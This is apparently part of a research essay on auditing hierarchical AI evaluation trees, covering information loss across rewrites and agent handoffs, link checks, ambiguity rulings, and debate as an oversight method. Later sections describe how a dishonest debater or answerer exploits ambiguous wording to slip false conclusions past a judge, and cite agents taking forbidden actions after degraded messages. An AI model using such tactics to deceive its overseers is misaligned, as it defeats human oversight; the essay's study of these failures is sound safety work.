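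### What repeated rewriting does to facts and hedges

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had language models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. In the original version of one news story, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After two rounds through Thai, there was a single slab, and the car was worth "up to" £50,000. After ten rounds, a bus had been fined $50,000 because of a falling rock. After 100, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation following an explosion.

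The researchers took 150 short texts from each of three collections (book summaries, film scripts and news) and measured what share of each text's facts still agreed with the original after language models translated or rephrased it. When Llama 3.1 8B translated news stories, this share fell about 4.5 times as steeply through Thai as through French. When two models took turns and each round went through four other languages, only about 5% of the facts still agreed with the original after ten rounds. Rephrasing in English also lost facts. Stricter instructions helped, and so did a temperature near zero, which makes a model's output less random. At that temperature, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed steady.

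Evaluation trees are unlikely to have 100 levels, and the models in this experiment had seven to nine billion parameters, far fewer than current leading models. The experiment is therefore more useful for showing how small, plausible changes accumulate than for estimating how quickly they do.

A single rewrite can remove a hedge. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. In one case, a report listed chronic lung disease as one of several possible explanations for extra space behind the breastbone, but the paraphrase gave it as the cause.

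Plain paraphrasing changed how certain the text sounded in 38% to 64% of the scientific sentences and 24% to 38% of the medical ones, depending on the model. Rewriting the findings as newspaper reports changed it in up to 75%. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a sentence more certain as to make it less certain. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people do this too, with media coverage exaggerating around 30% of scientific findings.

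Most of the change in the scientific sentences came with the first rewrite, while the change in the medical sentences kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of examples after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Instructions to preserve certainty reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Always choosing the most likely next word made it worse, so the low temperature that protected facts in Mohamed and colleagues' experiment may not protect hedges.

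Restating a subanswer in the parent's own words is similar to these paraphrases, and five levels of restating are comparable to the five rounds. But the models had no indication that anyone would rely on the exact degree of certainty. A parent answering a question about how certain something is might preserve that degree more carefully.

### What layered summaries lose

*BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) provides some early evidence about layered summaries. GPT-4 summarised 100 recent books in two ways. One method merged summaries of short sections level by level, as in Wu and colleagues' trees. The other kept a single running summary and updated it after each section. Human readers marked 353 passages as confusing in the merged summaries and 840 in the running ones.

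The most common problem was people, objects or places that the summary didn't explain enough, followed by events with missing details. But the readers had not read the books, so they could notice when a character appeared without introduction, but not when the summary turned a suspicion in the book into a fact. These counts therefore provide little evidence about most of the changes in the table at the start of this section. An auditor who sees only a node's answer has the same limitation as these readers.

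In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) later tested whether access to the source helps. They summarised 194 books and 151 sets of court documents, all longer than 100,000 tokens. In ordinary merging, the model at each level sees only the summaries from the level below. Ou and Lapata compared this with also giving the model sentences from the original text, and with giving it those sentences instead of the summaries.

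They scored each summary by how well its facts matched those in a summary by an expert. The results below are for the larger of their two models, with a separate program selecting the sentences:

| What the model saw when merging | Books | Court documents | Correct claims in one novel's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 42.2 | 48.2 | 59.1% |
| Summaries and original sentences | 45.6 | 49.7 | 72.7% |
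| Original sentences only | 23.5 | 42.7 | 48.8% |

Without the summaries, the model tended to focus on casual conversations and scene descriptions. The gains from adding sentences were modest, and the hand-checked figures in the last column cover a single book, so a few claims could account for that gap. Still, the results favour giving a parent each subanswer along with its supporting passage.

These systems have the same shape as an evaluation tree, and errors can pass upward in the same way. The main difference is that every node in them has the same vague task of summarising, while a child in an evaluation tree answers a specific question, which makes it clearer what to keep. Because the question is specific, losing a single condition can also reverse the parent's answer, whereas a book summary can lose many details and remain useful.

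### What agents lose when they hand over work

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured the loss in 56 small text-based games with hidden rules. A model that knew nothing about a game almost always failed, but 300 characters were enough to state all the rules. Liu compared one agent that played eight times and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that each played once and left a 300-character note for the next.

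All six models learned less in the chain. Between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from experience failed to get through. To find out why, Liu varied what the agents could read. These are the average scores, out of five, for the model gpt-6.1-sol on the ten games where it lost most:

| How an agent learned about earlier attempts | Score |
|---|---|
| A note written from the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
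| A note written from the full record of all attempts | 3.47 |
| The full record, with no note | 4.29 |
| One agent made all the attempts | 4.24 |

Handing the work to a new agent therefore barely lowered this model's score. Some of the loss came from shortening the record to 300 characters, but most came from writing each note from the previous one. The differences were smaller across all 56 games, where the ordinary chain scored 3.77, the chain with notes written from the full record scored 4.16, and the single agent scored 4.41.

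Errors in the notes also tended to last. For gpt-6.1-sol, a wrong statement about a rule reappeared in the next note 60% of the time, and the next writer corrected it only 16% of the time. A rule missing from one note appeared in the next 14% of the time. When a note stated a rule correctly, the next note did too 89% of the time.

A parent that sees only subanswers is like an agent writing from the previous note. Liu's results suggest letting the parent read the record behind its subanswers while still limiting how much it passes upward. The auditor would then need the same record. The comparison is limited because Liu attributes the loss to the fact that a note can hold only what its writer has already understood, and many of Liu's games took more than one attempt to work out. The child in the car example already knew the temperature or could easily have looked it up.

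Sun and colleagues' experiment is closer to the car example, because the first agent always understood the problem. It covered 1,296 trials in invented office tasks, each with an unmet condition that should have stopped an action. A reviewer with all the records identified the condition every time. A model then wrote a message for another agent, which had to act without seeing the full policy.

When the message repeated the condition in full, the condition stayed binding every time. When the message left the approval for someone else to handle, the condition stopped being binding in 76.7% of trials, and the next agent chose the forbidden action in 60.8%. Several rounds of compression weakened the condition in 97.2% of trials, but the next agent chose the forbidden action in only 31.9%.

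A good result can therefore hide a damaged message. In a separate test, 85.2% of agents took the forbidden action after reading damaged messages. Telling them to check for authorisation reduced this to 1.6%, although the messages were just as damaged. An auditor who looked only at the outcome would have no reason to fix the messages, and the next agent to rely on them might not check.

The experiment reproduces the relation between a child and a parent quite well, but its rates don't predict how often drift would occur in a real tree. Some messages came from prompts designed to put pressure on the condition, for example with a deadline or a supposed precedent. In the trials with several rounds, a model also simulated the whole chain in a single response.

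### Reading the child's question beside its answer

The easiest check is to read the child's question and answer together. This catches an answer to a different question, such as a range in city traffic when the parent's question was about motorways. It also catches a condition that appears in only one of the two. If the question is about the range at −7 °C and the answer is "520 km", the auditor can ask whether that figure is for −7 °C.

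This check doesn't detect context missing from both the question and the answer. For example, "What range did the car achieve?" and "520 km achieved" fit together, so the check finds no problem. It also doesn't detect an ambiguous word like "significant", which looks natural in both places.

### Restating the answer to the child

In a restatement check, the parent says what it takes the answer to mean, and the child's answerer confirms or corrects it. The restatement has to include how the parent will use the answer. The child will say yes to "So the car achieved 520 km?", but "So we can rely on 520 km in winter?" gives it a reason to mention the 23 °C. In the tyre example, "So the tyres add a lot of range?" would prompt the child to mention the 4 km.

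Asking the child is the most direct way to compare the two readings, but it works only if the child knows the answer. Someone standing in for the original answerer can only confirm what the notes say. A child that is a language model might also agree too readily. It is safer to ask the child to choose between two readings, such as "520 km in winter" and "520 km in mild weather", without revealing which one the parent assumed.

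None of the experiments above tested this check. The results on paraphrasing suggest keeping the child's original wording in the packet even after the child confirms the restatement. Otherwise each check adds another rewrite, which could turn "may" into "does".

### Requiring a fixed form

A designer can require every answer to include certain fields, such as the value, unit, population, conditions, evidence and degree of confidence. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes a similar system for engineering simulations, in which agents pass on work only through documents with a fixed structure and an engineer approves each document. The agent that runs the simulation receives the approved plan but not the original problem description, so it cannot recover a condition that is missing from the plan.

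A form can help keep conditions intact. Sun and colleagues used one with four fields: whether work must stop, what is missing, who can provide it, and what to do meanwhile. Compression that kept a fixed structure weakened 27.8% of conditions and never led to a forbidden action, while compression over several rounds without that structure weakened 97.2%. The two kinds of message may have differed in other ways, so the structure may not explain the whole gap.

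A more controlled test added all four fields to 64 damaged messages. The share of agents that recognised the condition rose from 6.2% to 99.2%, and none took the forbidden action. Leaving out the field that said work must stop reduced recognition to 40.6%, even with the other three fields present. Recognition stayed above 90% when any one of the other fields was left out.

Liu found no such benefit. Asking gpt-6.1-sol to list what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open gave a score of 1.57, slightly below the 1.65 for ordinary notes. With 600 characters, the list scored 1.95 and the ordinary note 2.48. The two findings are compatible, because Sun and colleagues restored information that the reviewer already had, while Liu's agents often didn't know what belonged in the list. A form that reminds a child to report the temperature only helps if the child has a way of knowing it.

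A form can also make a weak answer look reliable. Shi, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) that a neatly filled field looks checked even when the agent nearly chose a different value. A single confidence score doesn't show why the agent was unsure. "70% confident" could mean that the source was hard to read or that two sources disagreed, and the parent would need to respond differently in each case.

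Shi and colleagues propose passing on part of the model's internal state, which may preserve more of its uncertainty than words do. A human auditor couldn't read the internal state, so a short written reason for the doubt is more practical in an evaluation tree.

### Auditing the link itself

The remaining option is to treat the link between child and parent as a separate item to audit. The packet for a link contains:

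- the child's question and answer;
- the passage or finding that the answer rests on;
- the parent's question, and the sentence in which the parent uses the answer.

The auditor writes down what the child's evidence establishes and what the parent needs to be true, then decides whether the second follows from the first. The auditor can answer yes, no, or that the packet doesn't contain enough information to tell. For the tyres, the auditor would write "a 4 km gain, unlikely to be chance" and "a gain worth €400", and see that the second does not follow from the first.

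This check can catch every kind of change in the table if the packet includes the child's evidence. If the packet includes only the child's answer, the auditor may misread "significant" just as the parent did. Auditing every link also nearly doubles the number of items to audit, because a tree with *N* nodes has *N* − 1 links.

Belem and colleagues' method supports comparing the two versions directly. Older programs that rated the certainty of each text separately gave nearly everything a high score, so they missed changes. A model given both texts together did better. Its judgements correlated at 0.47 with the average view of human readers, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual reader. The researchers gave the model each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as a tie. The same precaution could be used when models audit links.

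The human readers agreed only weakly, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so a single auditor's opinion about a lost hedge is not very reliable. Larger changes seem easier to judge. In Sun and colleagues' study, a panel of five models that weren't given the origin of each message judged that the condition had lost its force in 90% of messages from the altered groups and under 2% of those from the intact or structured groups.

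### The four checks on the car's range

The table applies each check to the original subanswers, "500 km required" and "520 km achieved".

| Check | What happens | Does it catch the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the question beside the answer | "What range did the car achieve?" matches "520 km achieved" | No |
| Restate the answer | The parent asks "So it drives 520 km under the conditions in the requirement?" The child replies that the test was at 23 °C and that it doesn't know the requirement's conditions | Yes, if the parent then asks the other child |
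| Require a fixed form | With a field for test conditions, the answers become "500 km at −7 °C" and "520 km at 23 °C" | Yes, but a form with only a value, unit and confidence would miss it |
| Audit the link | The auditor sees 23 °C in the test report and looks up the conditions in the requirement | Yes, if the auditor may open both documents |

The restatement works only because the parent mentions conditions in general, as the earlier question "under what conditions?" did. With this form, the designer has to think of conditions only once, and every child then has to report them.

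Even a link auditor could approve the comparison in the harder version of the example, where no document in the tree mentions a temperature. A form with a temperature field would at least make both children write "not stated", which would show the parent that it can't yet compare the two figures.

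## Ruling on a question or answer that is unclear

An auditor who finds "not stated" where a temperature should be still has to rule on the node. The car meets the requirement if it drove its 520 km at −7 °C, but that conclusion doesn't follow if the weather was milder. The auditor can choose among six rulings, which differ in the resources they take, what a model learns from them, and how they affect whoever wrote the unclear question or answer.

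| Ruling | Cost | Training signal | What authors have reason to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass under the likeliest reading | Nothing at first, but a bad step may get through | Rewards steps that are sound only on a generous reading | Leave out any condition that would sink the step |
| Reject | The author redoes a step that may have been sound | Treats unclear steps as wrong ones | Write precisely, or pad answers with needless detail |
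| Return a verdict for each reading | One judgement per reading, and somebody may still have to find out which is right | Shows which condition the step depends on | State that condition next time |
| Ask the author | One question and a delay | Rewards the clarified step | Leave clarifying to the auditor, unless questions cost the author something |
| Open more context | Reading time | May reward an answer for facts its author left out | Rely on the auditor to look things up |
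| Abstain and send the node to a fuller review | The most reading, often by several people | None until the review ends | Write unclearly to put off a verdict |

A model trained on auditors' verdicts learns to write whatever they pass. It can't learn from a bare rejection whether the subtraction or the wording was at fault, so auditors should label unclear steps separately from wrong ones. An auditor who asks the author for clarification should add the reply to the packet, or the next reader will face the same ambiguity.

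Asking the author helps only if the author has a fact to report. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), which discusses models that grade text against a rubric, points out that a detailed rubric can remove ambiguity but leave vagueness, where a term's meaning is clear but its boundary is fuzzy. The laboratory knows whether it tested the car at −7 °C or 23 °C. But nobody can look up whether 8 °C counts as "cold weather", so whoever wrote the question has to decide.

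### Checking whether the ambiguity matters

An auditor who considers each reading separately may find that they all lead to the same verdict. Suppose the child had returned "390 km achieved" without a temperature, and the parent had concluded that the car fails its requirement of 500 km at −7 °C. Cold weather shortens a car's range, so the conclusion follows whether the test took place at −7 °C or 23 °C, and the auditor can pass the step without asking for the temperature.

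*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can make this kind of judgement. It uses medical scoring systems, such as one that estimates stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat. That system gives two points for an earlier stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over. Two points are enough for high risk, so a patient who has already had a stroke is at high risk whatever else is missing from the record. If a patient has diabetes but no heart failure or earlier stroke, is under 75, and has no blood pressure on record, the score could be 1 or 2, and nobody can tell from the record whether the risk is high.

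Let *S*<sub>min</sub> and *S*<sub>max</sub> be the lowest and highest scores that the known facts allow, and let *T* be the threshold. The verdict is certain if *S*<sub>min</sub> ≥ *T* or *S*<sub>max</sub> < *T*.

The researchers wrote 94 cases based on 16 scoring systems and tested eight models, each only on the systems it could explain correctly. The models answered "met", "not met" or "unable to determine". The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models when they reasoned step by step. In the last column, the prompt also told them to choose "unable to determine" when uncertain.

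| Model | All facts given | Missing facts can't change the verdict | Missing facts could change the verdict | The same cases, with the extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96 | 81 | 57 | 57 |
| o3-pro | 100 | 97 | 38 | 47 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 100 | 50 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 81 | 73 | 86 |

Each percentage is based on only about 20 to 32 cases, but nearly all the models did well with complete information and often gave a definite verdict when they should have abstained. Of the 125 errors the researchers classified, 102 came from assuming a plausible value for a missing fact. In the car example, a model auditor making this error would assume both figures were for the same temperature and pass the step.

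The extra instruction reduced these errors for most models, but it also made some abstain unnecessarily. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on cases where the missing facts couldn't matter. Asking the models to check their own answers didn't solve the problem either. A designer could instead list the possible readings and ask for a separate verdict on each, so that the model doesn't have to identify them itself, though Watanabe and colleagues did not test this.

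Forcing auditors to choose between pass and fail also hides ambiguity from whoever checks their work. Suppose two auditors both think either verdict on a step is reasonable, but one passes doubtful steps and the other fails them. They will give opposite verdicts on every such step, even though they agree about it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this forced choice with letting raters mark every verdict they find reasonable.

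One study used five commercial models to judge whether online comments were toxic. The usual way to choose a judge is to see which model agrees best with a single human label for each item. This method picked a judge that performed 34% worse than the one picked by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings. In a pass-or-fail audit, adding "either" as a third option would capture the same information, as long as auditors always used it when both verdicts were reasonable.

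### Honest authors are ambiguous too

A rule that rejects every ambiguous step would penalize many honest authors. In late 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates about physics puzzles in which one expert defended the right answer and another a wrong one. Each argument was limited to 250 characters. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that it is very difficult to refer precisely to a concept in so little space, especially one the judge doesn't know. Several of the puzzles were also underspecified, which the team noticed only when they tried to construct a dishonest argument and found a reasonable case for another answer.

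The proportion of honest authors matters as well. Suppose that 90 of 100 authors are honest, and that 30% of the honest ones and 60% of the dishonest ones write an ambiguous step. Honest authors then write 27 ambiguous steps and dishonest authors write six. Rejecting all 33 would mostly punish honest authors, even though dishonest authors are twice as likely to write one.

Dishonest participants can also exploit a strict rule against ambiguity. In the OpenAI debates, they sometimes pretended not to understand a question or complained that it was too poorly specified to answer. When an honest debater asked about an iceberg whose density varied, the opponent stalled by asking what "the density varying" meant. If a complaint of ambiguity were enough to reject a step, a dishonest critic could complain about almost any sentence. A critic should therefore have to state two reasonable readings and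 show that they lead to different verdicts.

If auditors accepted all ambiguity, authors would have no reason to use any of their 250 characters to state conditions. As a compromise, the auditor's question can carry a smaller penalty for the author than a rejection, and the auditor can reject the step only if the author can't or won't clarify it. Honest authors then lose little from an occasional unclear sentence, but still have a reason to write clearly. This works less well if the author invents a convenient meaning when asked, so the auditor needs to question a suspected deceiver repeatedly.

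### Passing, rejecting or asking: an example with numbers

The best ruling depends on how likely the step is to be unsound and how large a loss each mistake causes. Let *p* be the probability that the author meant something that makes the step unsound. The loss is 50 for passing a bad step, 10 for rejecting a good one, and 3 for asking, perhaps measured in minutes of somebody's time. The average loss is then 50*p* for passing and 10(1 − *p*) for rejecting.

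Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 20% chance (*p* = 0.2) that the 520 km was for milder weather. The expected loss is 50 × 0.2 = 10 from passing and 10 × 0.8 = 8 from rejecting. If the author's reply always settles the matter, the loss from asking is 3. Passing is better than asking only if 50*p* < 3, so *p* must be below 0.06. Rejecting is better than asking only if 10(1 − *p*) < 3, so *p* must be above 0.7.

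Now suppose the reply settles the matter only 60% of the time, and otherwise leaves the auditor no wiser. The auditor then has to choose the cheaper of passing and rejecting, so the average cost of asking is

3 + 0.4 × min(50*p*, 10(1 − *p*)).

At *p* = 0.2 this is 3 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.2. Asking is still the best ruling, but by a much smaller margin, and it is now worthwhile over a narrower range:

| | Reply always settles the matter | Reply settles it 60% of the time |
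|---|---|---|
| Average cost of passing at *p* = 0.2 | 10 | 10 |
| Average cost of rejecting at *p* = 0.2 | 8 | 8 |
| Average cost of asking at *p* = 0.2 | 3 | 6.2 |
| Passing is best when *p* is below | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Rejecting is best when *p* is above | 0.70 | 0.50 |

At *p* = 0.2, asking still has a lower expected loss than rejecting if the reply settles the matter more than 37.5% of the time. A fuller review can also be worthwhile after an unhelpful reply. If the review adds a loss of 6 and always settles the matter, asking first and reviewing only the unresolved cases gives an expected loss of 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 5.4.

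A reply can also mislead the auditor. If every reply seems conclusive but a fraction *e* of them lead to the wrong verdict, asking has an expected loss of 3 + 18*e* at *p* = 0.2, because the average loss from a wrong verdict is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 18. Rejecting is the better ruling when more than about 28% of replies mislead the auditor.

The harm from passing a bad step depends on the rest of the tree. It may be small if the parent has other good evidence for its conclusion. If the harm is 10 instead of 50, the expected harm from passing at *p* = 0.2 is only 2, so the auditor shouldn't bother to ask.

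The weakest part of the calculation is *p*, because it is the auditor's guess. An auditor who never thinks of the second reading in effect sets *p* to zero and passes the step.

### Whether models notice missing information and ask

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI agents ask for missing information during long tasks. They started with tasks that had complete instructions, such as finding information with several software tools or repairing code. A language model identified goals, constraints, data sources and background knowledge that could be removed from the instructions. The researchers then removed one or two of these details and had agents attempt each new version several times.

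They classified a missing detail as critical if the agents always failed without it, and as harmless if they reliably worked it out. Versions where the outcome varied fell in between. The final set had 285 versions of tasks from three existing benchmarks. In some runs, the agents could question a simulated user, another model that knew the missing details.

The table gives results for 100 versions of the tool-using tasks. Each score is the percentage of tasks that an agent completed in at least one of three attempts. Several scores in the first column are 100 because the researchers selected tasks that three of these models could already complete.

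| Model | Complete instructions | Details missing, no user to ask | Details missing, user available | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50% |

Asking helped every model, but none fully made up for the missing details. On code repair, three of the four models tested asked in 12% of attempts or fewer, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and raised its score from 69 to 91, slightly above its 88 with complete instructions.

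Agents sometimes handled a vague detail worse than a missing one. When the researchers replaced a detail with a phrase like "the file" or "an appropriate color", agents often made a confident but wrong assumption. Deleting the detail could make it easier for them to notice that something was missing. An auditor can make a similar mistake with "What range did the car achieve?", because nothing in the wording shows that the temperature has been left out.

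The researchers also varied how disruptive a question seemed by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it waiting to help, or that the user was a busy executive to be interrupted only to avoid a factual failure. With the executive, it asked 124 questions in 300 attempts, and its average progress on the tasks rose by 16.7 percentage points. With the waiting user, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. The extra 142 questions added 8.9 points, less than half as much per question as the first 124. Pu and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask when the expected value of the information outweighs the disruption of interrupting someone, but they leave the full calculation to future work.

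The questions were often poorly worded as well. A model reviewing the attempts found problems with question quality in 97% of those where GPT-5.2 asked a question. The most common problem across all the models was combining several questions into one. An auditor would do better to ask "At what temperature did the car drive 520 km?" than to ask about temperature, speed and load together.

Earlier studies also found that models tend to guess. In a 2025 experiment by Yang and colleagues, reported in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), models silently filled in omitted facts 41.1% of the time. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which includes science and mathematics questions with missing context, found that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, although it improved their accuracy on reasoning tests. An auditor chosen for its skill at finding logical errors may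 therefore be more likely to guess when a fact is missing.

The same failure occurs when agents work together. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,642 records of multi-agent systems and identified 14 kinds of failure. Proceeding on a wrong assumption instead of asking for clarification made up 6.8% of the failures, while withholding information made up only 0.85%. In one example, a supervisor agent never asks for the information it lacks. These percentages probably understate the problem for an evaluation tree, because a wrong guess can lead to other kinds of failure. Verification was also often weak, so an auditor could not rely on a later check to catch the guess.

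*AgentAsk* (2025) proposes a separate module that checks each message between agents for likely misunderstandings and asks a short clarifying question if it finds one. In an evaluation tree, such a module could check each subanswer before the parent uses it, so the parent and the auditor wouldn't have to notice ambiguities without help.

### What to do with the reply

A model that receives the missing fact may still not use it properly. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split complete instructions for six kinds of task into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. They ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and average performance was 39% lower than when the models received the complete instructions at once.

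When the models received all the pieces in a single message, they reached 95.1% of their performance with the original instructions, so splitting the text did little harm. The problem was that the models answered too early, guessed the missing details, and then relied on those answers even after learning the facts.

Most of the decline came from inconsistency. For each instruction, the researchers ran ten conversations and compared a model's best results (90th percentile) with its worst (10th percentile). The best results fell by about 16%, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled, so a model could do well in one conversation and fail in another with the same facts.

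Restating all the facts at the end helped, though the models still did worse than when they had everything from the start. Warning them that the instructions would be incomplete raised scores by only about 1%. Laban and colleagues recommend starting a new conversation with all the requirements in one message.

An auditor's question creates the same situation, so after the author replies, a designer should give the clarified step to a fresh copy of the auditor. A copy that has already written "the step follows" may defend that verdict. This extrapolates from the experiment, where the models produced answers rather than judging them. The simulated users were also more orderly than real ones, and newer models may recover better.

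More recent evidence from debates between models also suggests that an early misreading can persist despite later corrections. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared 3,211 failed debates with 500 successful ones. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but 60% of the failed debates kept a wrong framing of the problem from round to round, compared with 8% of the successful ones. Since 91.2% of the successful debates also contained some error, recovering from mistakes mattered more than avoiding them.

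Their results also suggest what a fuller review should include. On two sets of questions that required facts from several documents, letting the agents retrieve evidence reduced failures from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing a team from three agents to seven made no significant difference, and larger teams more often suppressed a correct minority answer. The agents were openly available models, many of them small, so the effects may differ in size for leading models. Still, a review of the car node would probably gain more from the test report than from four extra auditors with the same packet.

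### Repairing a failing node

Once the auditor knows why a node failed, somebody can repair it by adding the missing context or by splitting its question further. An early example of this approach comes from Ought. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, built programs that used a language model to answer questions about medical trials. They improved each program in a loop:

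1. Split the task into a few simple steps.
2. Run the program on papers for which the correct answers are known.
3. Score the results.
4. Trace each wrong answer back to the step that caused it.
5. Repair that step, then run the program again.

In one task, the program had to decide whether a trial used a placebo. The first version picked the paragraph that seemed most relevant and gave it to the model. It got 14 of 48 trials wrong. All 14 had used a placebo, but the program hadn't picked the paragraph that said so most clearly. When the researchers split the question further, asking the model about every paragraph and combining the answers, accuracy rose from 71% to 98%. A much simpler program that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" reached 94%, so splitting the question was only slightly better than a good search here.

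Adding context had mixed results. In another task, the program listed the experiments in a paper, the groups in each experiment, and how well each group kept to its treatment. The researchers tried several repairs, with these percentages of correct answers:

| Version of the program | Experiments | Groups | Keeping to treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 55 | 53 |
| Better selection of paragraphs | 55 | 78 | 61 |
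| Better selection, with context added to each paragraph | 65 | 75 | 54 |
| Better selection, with examples of good answers | 70 | 86 | 70 |

Reppert and colleagues compared the third version with the original and concluded that added context helped on the first two tasks. But the third version also selected paragraphs better. The second version differs from the third only in lacking the added context. Compared with the second, the third did better on experiments, slightly worse on groups, and clearly worse on keeping to treatment. For that last task, the relevant paragraphs mostly made sense alone, and the extra text added noise.

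More often, the model had no clear standard for how detailed an answer should be. It might report that participants kept to the treatment well but leave out the figures. Examples of good answers helped more than context because they showed what to include. The experiment used a model from 2022. The researchers could also always check a repair against the correct answer, which an auditor in an evaluation tree usually can't do.

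Either repair works for the car node. The parent can add the temperature to the child's question or, if it doesn't have the temperature yet, split the question and ask about the requirement's conditions first. The node's answer then changes from yes to no, so the auditor has to check the new step. Every node above it that relied on the "yes" also needs a new answer and a new audit.

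## Questioning an answerer who exploits ambiguity

Repairing the car node is easy if the child's answerer gives the temperature as soon as somebody asks. But an answerer who wants a bad node to pass can keep the wording loose, wait to see which part of the argument is attacked, and then decide what the words meant. Researchers encountered this tactic while studying debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a training method in *AI safety via debate*, hoping that a judge who couldn't answer a question alone could still pick the winner.

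Barnes and colleagues tried this with human debaters in 2019, using the physics puzzles mentioned earlier. They wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. The first debates were free-form and didn't work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the discussion away from weak parts of their case.

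The team therefore had each debater support a position with two to four claims, all within the 250-character limit. The next round dealt with one disputed claim, and the judge decided the debate on the last and narrowest claim. These rules made it harder to change the subject, but they let a dishonest debater decide later what an earlier claim had meant.

### One claim, two readings

Suppose the dishonest debater wants the judge to accept a false conclusion, *Y*. The argument has two parts:

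1. *X* is true.
2. If *X* is true, then *Y* is true.

The debater words *X* so that it has two reasonable readings. *X*<sub>1</sub> is true but doesn't imply *Y*, while *X*<sub>2</sub> implies *Y* but is false. The debater claims to have meant *X*<sub>1</sub> if the opponent attacks part 1, and *X*<sub>2</sub> if the opponent attacks part 2. Either defence sounds fine to a judge concentrating on one part of the argument.

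In the car example, *X* is "520 km achieved", which has one reading for each of the two temperatures. The child left out the temperature by accident, but a child that did so on purpose would have produced the same packet.

This trick closely resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim but defends only a more modest one when challenged.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The argument narrows to the claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater gets five by adding three primes up to 5 (2, 3 and 5) to two "between 5 and 10" (5 and 7). This counts 5 twice, but the word "between" hides the mistake.

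| Does "between 5 and 10" include 5? | Primes in that range | Is "two primes between 5 and 10" true? | Do the two counts add up to the primes up to 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 and 7 | Yes | No, because 5 counts twice |
| No | 7 | No | Yes |

The argument fails on either reading, but the opponent has to know which one to attack, and here a single question would be enough to find out. The opponent attacks the count of two if the debater says the range starts above 5, and the addition if the debater says it includes 5.

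### What does an iceberg displace?

In a harder case from the physics debates, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water, and the question is what happens to the water level. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and "its displacement increases", so the water spills over.

A floating object displaces its own weight of water. The air weighs almost nothing, so letting it out leaves the total displacement unchanged and the water doesn't spill. But more of the ice is now below the waterline, so the ice alone displaces more water than before. The debater could say that "the iceberg" meant only the ice when the opponent disputed the increase, and the ice and the air together when the opponent disputed the spill.

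The honest debater can try to explain this to the judge. Barnes and colleagues suggest a sentence saying that the other debater used total displacement in the main argument but is now defending only the displacement of the ice. That sentence is 222 characters long, nearly the whole 250-character allowance. Explanations like this didn't work reliably, and the team expected the problem to get much worse with concepts less familiar than volume and displacement.

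### Why one question may not be enough

The phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg" is ambiguous in three ways. The iceberg may or may not include the air bubble. "Displacement due to" could refer to the volume of ice under water or to the water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside, and weight could mean either the downward force on the tub or mass times gravity, which differ slightly because the surrounding air holds the iceberg up a little. The phrase could also cover displaced water, displaced air, or both. That makes as many as 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations, and asking whether the iceberg includes the air bubble still leaves nine.

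Each further question takes up some of the judge's attention, and the answers can also contain ambiguous words. If nobody can define the concept precisely in a text short enough for the judge to read, at least two readings always remain, and the dishonest debater can keep choosing between them.

Barnes and colleagues support this with an argument about a long calculation. Suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with 2<sup>30</sup> (about a billion) steps, and the dishonest debater claims a wrong result. At each step, the computer's memory holds far more digits than the judge could read.

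If the judge could read the whole memory, finding the error would be easy. The honest debater would ask what the memory contained halfway through. At least one half of the calculation must then contain an error, so the honest debater would pick a half that does and ask about its midpoint. Repeating this for 30 rounds would leave only one step to check.

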